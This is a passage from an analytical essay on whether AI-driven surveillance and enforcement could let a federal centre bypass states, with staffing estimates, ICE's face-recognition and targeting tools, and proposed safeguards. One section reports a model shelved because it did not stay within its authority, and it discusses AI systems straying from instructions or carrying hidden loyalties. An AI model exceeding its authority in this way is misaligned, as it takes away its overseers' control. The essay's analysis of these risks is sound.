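The centre would then have to arrest all 10,890 people. The Minneapolis operation of 2025–26 used about three federal agents for every four arrests. At that rate, an operation of similar length would need about 8,200 agents. The centre would also need about 2,700 guards to hold the prisoners, if one guard on duty can watch 20 of them and it takes five employees to keep one post filled day and night.

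| For one million residents | People |
|---|---|
| Stasi ratio, 1989 | 5,600 employees and 11,500 informers |
| Reviewing everything without software | 69,000 |
| Reviewing only what software flags | 150 |
| Arresting everyone flagged, at the Minneapolis rate | 8,200 |
| Guarding them | 2,700 |
| State and local sworn officers in the United States, on average | 2,400 |
| Federal officers of all kinds, on average | 400 |

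The Minneapolis rate may be too pessimistic, because many of those agents spent their time facing crowds. At ICE's national pace in August 2026, with police in Texas and Florida helping, the arrests would take about 4,700 officers a month. Careful reviewers would help more. If they cleared nine in ten of the wrongly flagged people, 1,900 would remain, and the centre would need about 1,400 agents and 500 guards, together still about thirteen times the number of reviewers.

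So automated review moves the shortage from watching people to arresting and detaining them, and in the United States the states and their counties have most of the police and jail cells. This is the most serious problem with the four-step argument as it stands. Bullock and colleagues expect AI agents to take on many, perhaps most, "screen-based tasks", which don't include physically removing someone from his house.

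Instead of making ten thousand arrests, a centre might jail 50 leaders and rely on everyone else knowing that it reads their messages. It might also punish people without sending anyone to their homes. In February 2022 Canada's federal government used emergency powers against truck drivers who were blocking central Ottawa in protest at Covid rules. The federal police gave names to the banks, which froze about 280 accounts. Several premiers had objected to the emergency powers, but the freeze did not require their officials' help. A federal court found the use of the powers unlawful, but only in 2024, long after the protest had ended. Software could do the whole job in such cases, because reading messages and freezing accounts both happen on computers.

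### The tools ICE bought

American immigration enforcement is the best recent test of whether software can make up for uncooperative states. In 2025 ICE officers began using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a photograph of someone's face with about 200 million images in government databases. Illinois and Chicago, which sued over the app and other tactics in January 2026, said agents had used it more than 100,000 times. ICE has also paid the software company Palantir for tools that help it choose targets. The news site 404 Media reported in January 2026 that one of them maps possible targets and scores how likely each address is to be correct. An officer in a sanctuary city can therefore draw up a list and identify people on the street without the city's help.

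Those tools make mistakes. Even if the face software wrongly matched two strangers only once in a million comparisons, a search through 200 million images would produce about 200 wrong faces, and the officer would depend on the right one scoring higher. 404 Media reported that the app gave two different wrong names for a woman whom agents detained in Oregon. Bennie Thompson, a Democratic congressman, said ICE had told his staff that a match was definitive and that officers could disregard a birth certificate that contradicted it, which would remove one way to catch a wrong match.

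ICE's address scores have not replaced local knowledge either. In late 2025 the agency looked for private firms to confirm where immigrants lived, partly by checking in person. In January 2026 agents in St Paul broke down the door of ChongLy Thao, an American citizen, and led him out into the snow in his underwear. The government said they were looking for two sex offenders. According to Minnesota's prison commissioner, one of the two was already in a state prison. Whether or not software picked the address, the state government had information about that man's location that the agents lacked.

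Software also caused trouble in hiring. NBC News reported in January 2026 that ICE had used an AI tool to find recruits with police experience, who could take a shorter course. The tool picked out people whose CVs contained the word "officer", so some recruits with no such experience went to field offices after too little training. ICE also doubled its force in the year it acquired these tools, and Homan still wanted access to Minnesota's jails, which suggests that the tools did not remove the need for staff or local cooperation.

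Immigration is an awkward test because ICE wants to remove large numbers of people, not only to frighten them. A centre that wanted only obedience could manage with less. A tax office that Bullock and colleagues mention had the opposite problem. Its software correctly identified fraudulent firms, which inspectors confirmed did not exist, but the office acted late and inconsistently because it had no procedure for dealing with the results.

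The evidence from China is better for the four-step argument. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman combined records of government purchases of face-recognition systems with data on protests. After unrest in an area, its police bought more of these systems. Because people protest more on fine days, the economists used the weather to test whether the purchases worked. Good weather increased unrest less in places that had already bought more of the technology. This is fairly strong evidence that the technology suppresses protest, and there is little sign that Beijing needed to replace anyone. But the buyers were mostly local police departments. The technology made local officials more effective at a job the centre wanted done, which does not show that the centre could do it without them.

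### Would AI obey better than officials?

The Stasi knew a great deal about the people who marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989. About 70,000 came, and some 8,000 police, soldiers and militiamen were waiting for them. The security forces did not attack, and a month later the Berlin Wall opened. East Berlin had sent no clear order, the crowd was larger than expected, and three local party officials had joined a public appeal for calm. Better surveillance would hardly have changed what happened in Leipzig. To do that, AI would have had to replace the 8,000 or the commanders who hesitated.

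Kulveit and colleagues think governments will find AI attractive because AI systems, "if successfully controlled", "do not form independent power bases" or challenge orders out of conviction. Developers have not met that condition reliably. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). A centre that put such a system in charge of arrests or payments could not be sure the system would follow its orders.

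*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states depend on a strong security apparatus that answers to nobody, and AI brings new ways to hack or misuse it. Nobody can punish an AI system, and it has none of the loyalty, honour or willingness to sacrifice on which strong states have relied. This should worry a dictator, but it offers a governor little reassurance. A guardsman who refuses to fire on his neighbours has a reason that he can explain to other guardsmen, whereas nothing makes an AI system that strays from its instructions do so in favour of the governor's state, and it might do more to that state than the centre intended.

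AI may also make refusals less independent of one another. If an order needs ten officers, and each independently has a one-in-ten chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 65 per cent. Real officers influence one another, so the true figure is lower. If ten copies of the same model receive the order, and the model has a one-in-ten chance of refusing, the chance is only 10 per cent, because either all of them refuse or none does. But if the model refuses, the centre loses the whole force at once. A centre would presumably test for that before relying on the model, and retrain it if it refused.

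### Who gets the AI first

The third step, that the centre will be ahead, has the least evidence. Governments mostly buy AI from companies, which also sell to states and cities. A state attorney general can use the same software as the Justice Department to draft a lawsuit or search a million pages of federal documents. A governor could use it to find residents whom the centre had mistakenly cut off from benefits. If AI spreads to private groups and weakens the state, as Bullock and colleagues fear, it would weaken the centre as well as its subunits.

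Still, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that if growth speeds up over time, a small early lead becomes proportionally larger, even if everyone is on the same path. Suppose one side is a year ahead. If capability doubles every year, that side always has twice the other's capability. But if the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes a quarter less time than the last, the lead grows from twofold to fourfold in about 21 months. This affects a federation only if the centre can keep the best systems from its subunits, which it might do through secret military versions or by pressuring suppliers.

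Suppliers can also refuse the centre. In February 2026 Anthropic would not let the US defence department use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said included similar limits. In March a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the measures against Anthropic, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related measure.

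It takes some conviction for a company to refuse the centre and lose its government business, but the refusal protects a subunit only if the centre can't find another supplier. The centre can also press companies to withdraw products from the public. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app on which people reported sightings of immigration agents, after the US attorney general demanded it, so the federal government did not have to overrule any state.

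The replies about courts and data are stronger, since software that selects targets depends on its records. When a court keeps a state's food-aid files from the federal government, it also keeps them out of the software. Courts can slow arrests too, because officers generally need a judge's warrant to force their way into a home, and someone has to persuade the judge. In January 2026 the Associated Press reported that an internal ICE memo told officers they could rely on the agency's own warrants to arrest people with final deportation orders. Such a rule would be useful to a centre with more names than its judges could handle.

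### What could protect the subunits

*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that developers and governments make AI systems refuse to help with a seizure of power, check them for hidden loyalties and give several institutions access to the strongest ones. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes more broadly that AI agents should refuse to break important laws, especially when they work for the government. This would be a safeguard against an order to arrest a state legislature, but it would do less in most disputes within federations, where each side claims that the law supports it. In June 2025 an appeals court let Trump keep control of California's National Guard, and 16 months later the same court ruled that he had taken it unlawfully. An AI system that followed the courts would have obeyed him in the meantime. In Prussia in 1932, it would probably have worked for Papen's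 commissioners, as the police did.

Much also depends on who can change the model. If the centre can retrain it, a refusal lasts only until the next update. Giving several institutions access seems more useful to subunits, especially if states are included, because a governor who could inspect the federal system's instructions would at least know that they had changed. The right to turn down funding conditions that Mei and Broyde describe would help a state keep control of its own systems. That right may matter soon, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws his administration found onerous.

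A subunit can also try to keep control of its data by answering and recording individual requests instead of handing over a copy. This is difficult because the subunit may not know where its data go. In August 2025 an Illinois audit found that Flock, a company whose cameras read number plates for local police, had let the federal border agency search Illinois data despite a state law restricting such use. Flock said it had paused its federal pilot programmes. That November, Democratic members of Congress warned governors that ICE could look up drivers' records through a shared police network, apparently without many state officials knowing. Some of these gaps are easy to close once found, but ICE also buys records from commercial data brokers, which no governor can withhold.

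The staffing figures support a third proposal, requiring human officers for arrests, detention and any use of force. The centre would still be short of officers, and those it had could refuse orders. The rule would need exceptions, since police already send robots into buildings where a gunman is hiding. The larger weakness is that human officers often obey, as the agents in Minneapolis did, and the soldiers who took Anthony Burns to his ship. Local officers who live among the people they arrest may be more reluctant, and Germany gets some of this effect by having Land police collect families for deportation. An American state couldn't impose such a rule on federal agents, as the Ninth Circuit's ruling on identification shows, so Congress would have to pass it, preferably before any president had a force that didn't need people.

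The rule would have to bind states too, because a governor with automated police could coerce a minority within the state, just as the centre might coerce a state. It would also have to require a human decision before the government freezes a bank account or cuts off a benefit, because these coercive acts take the fewest people and a centre could carry them out in every state at once.
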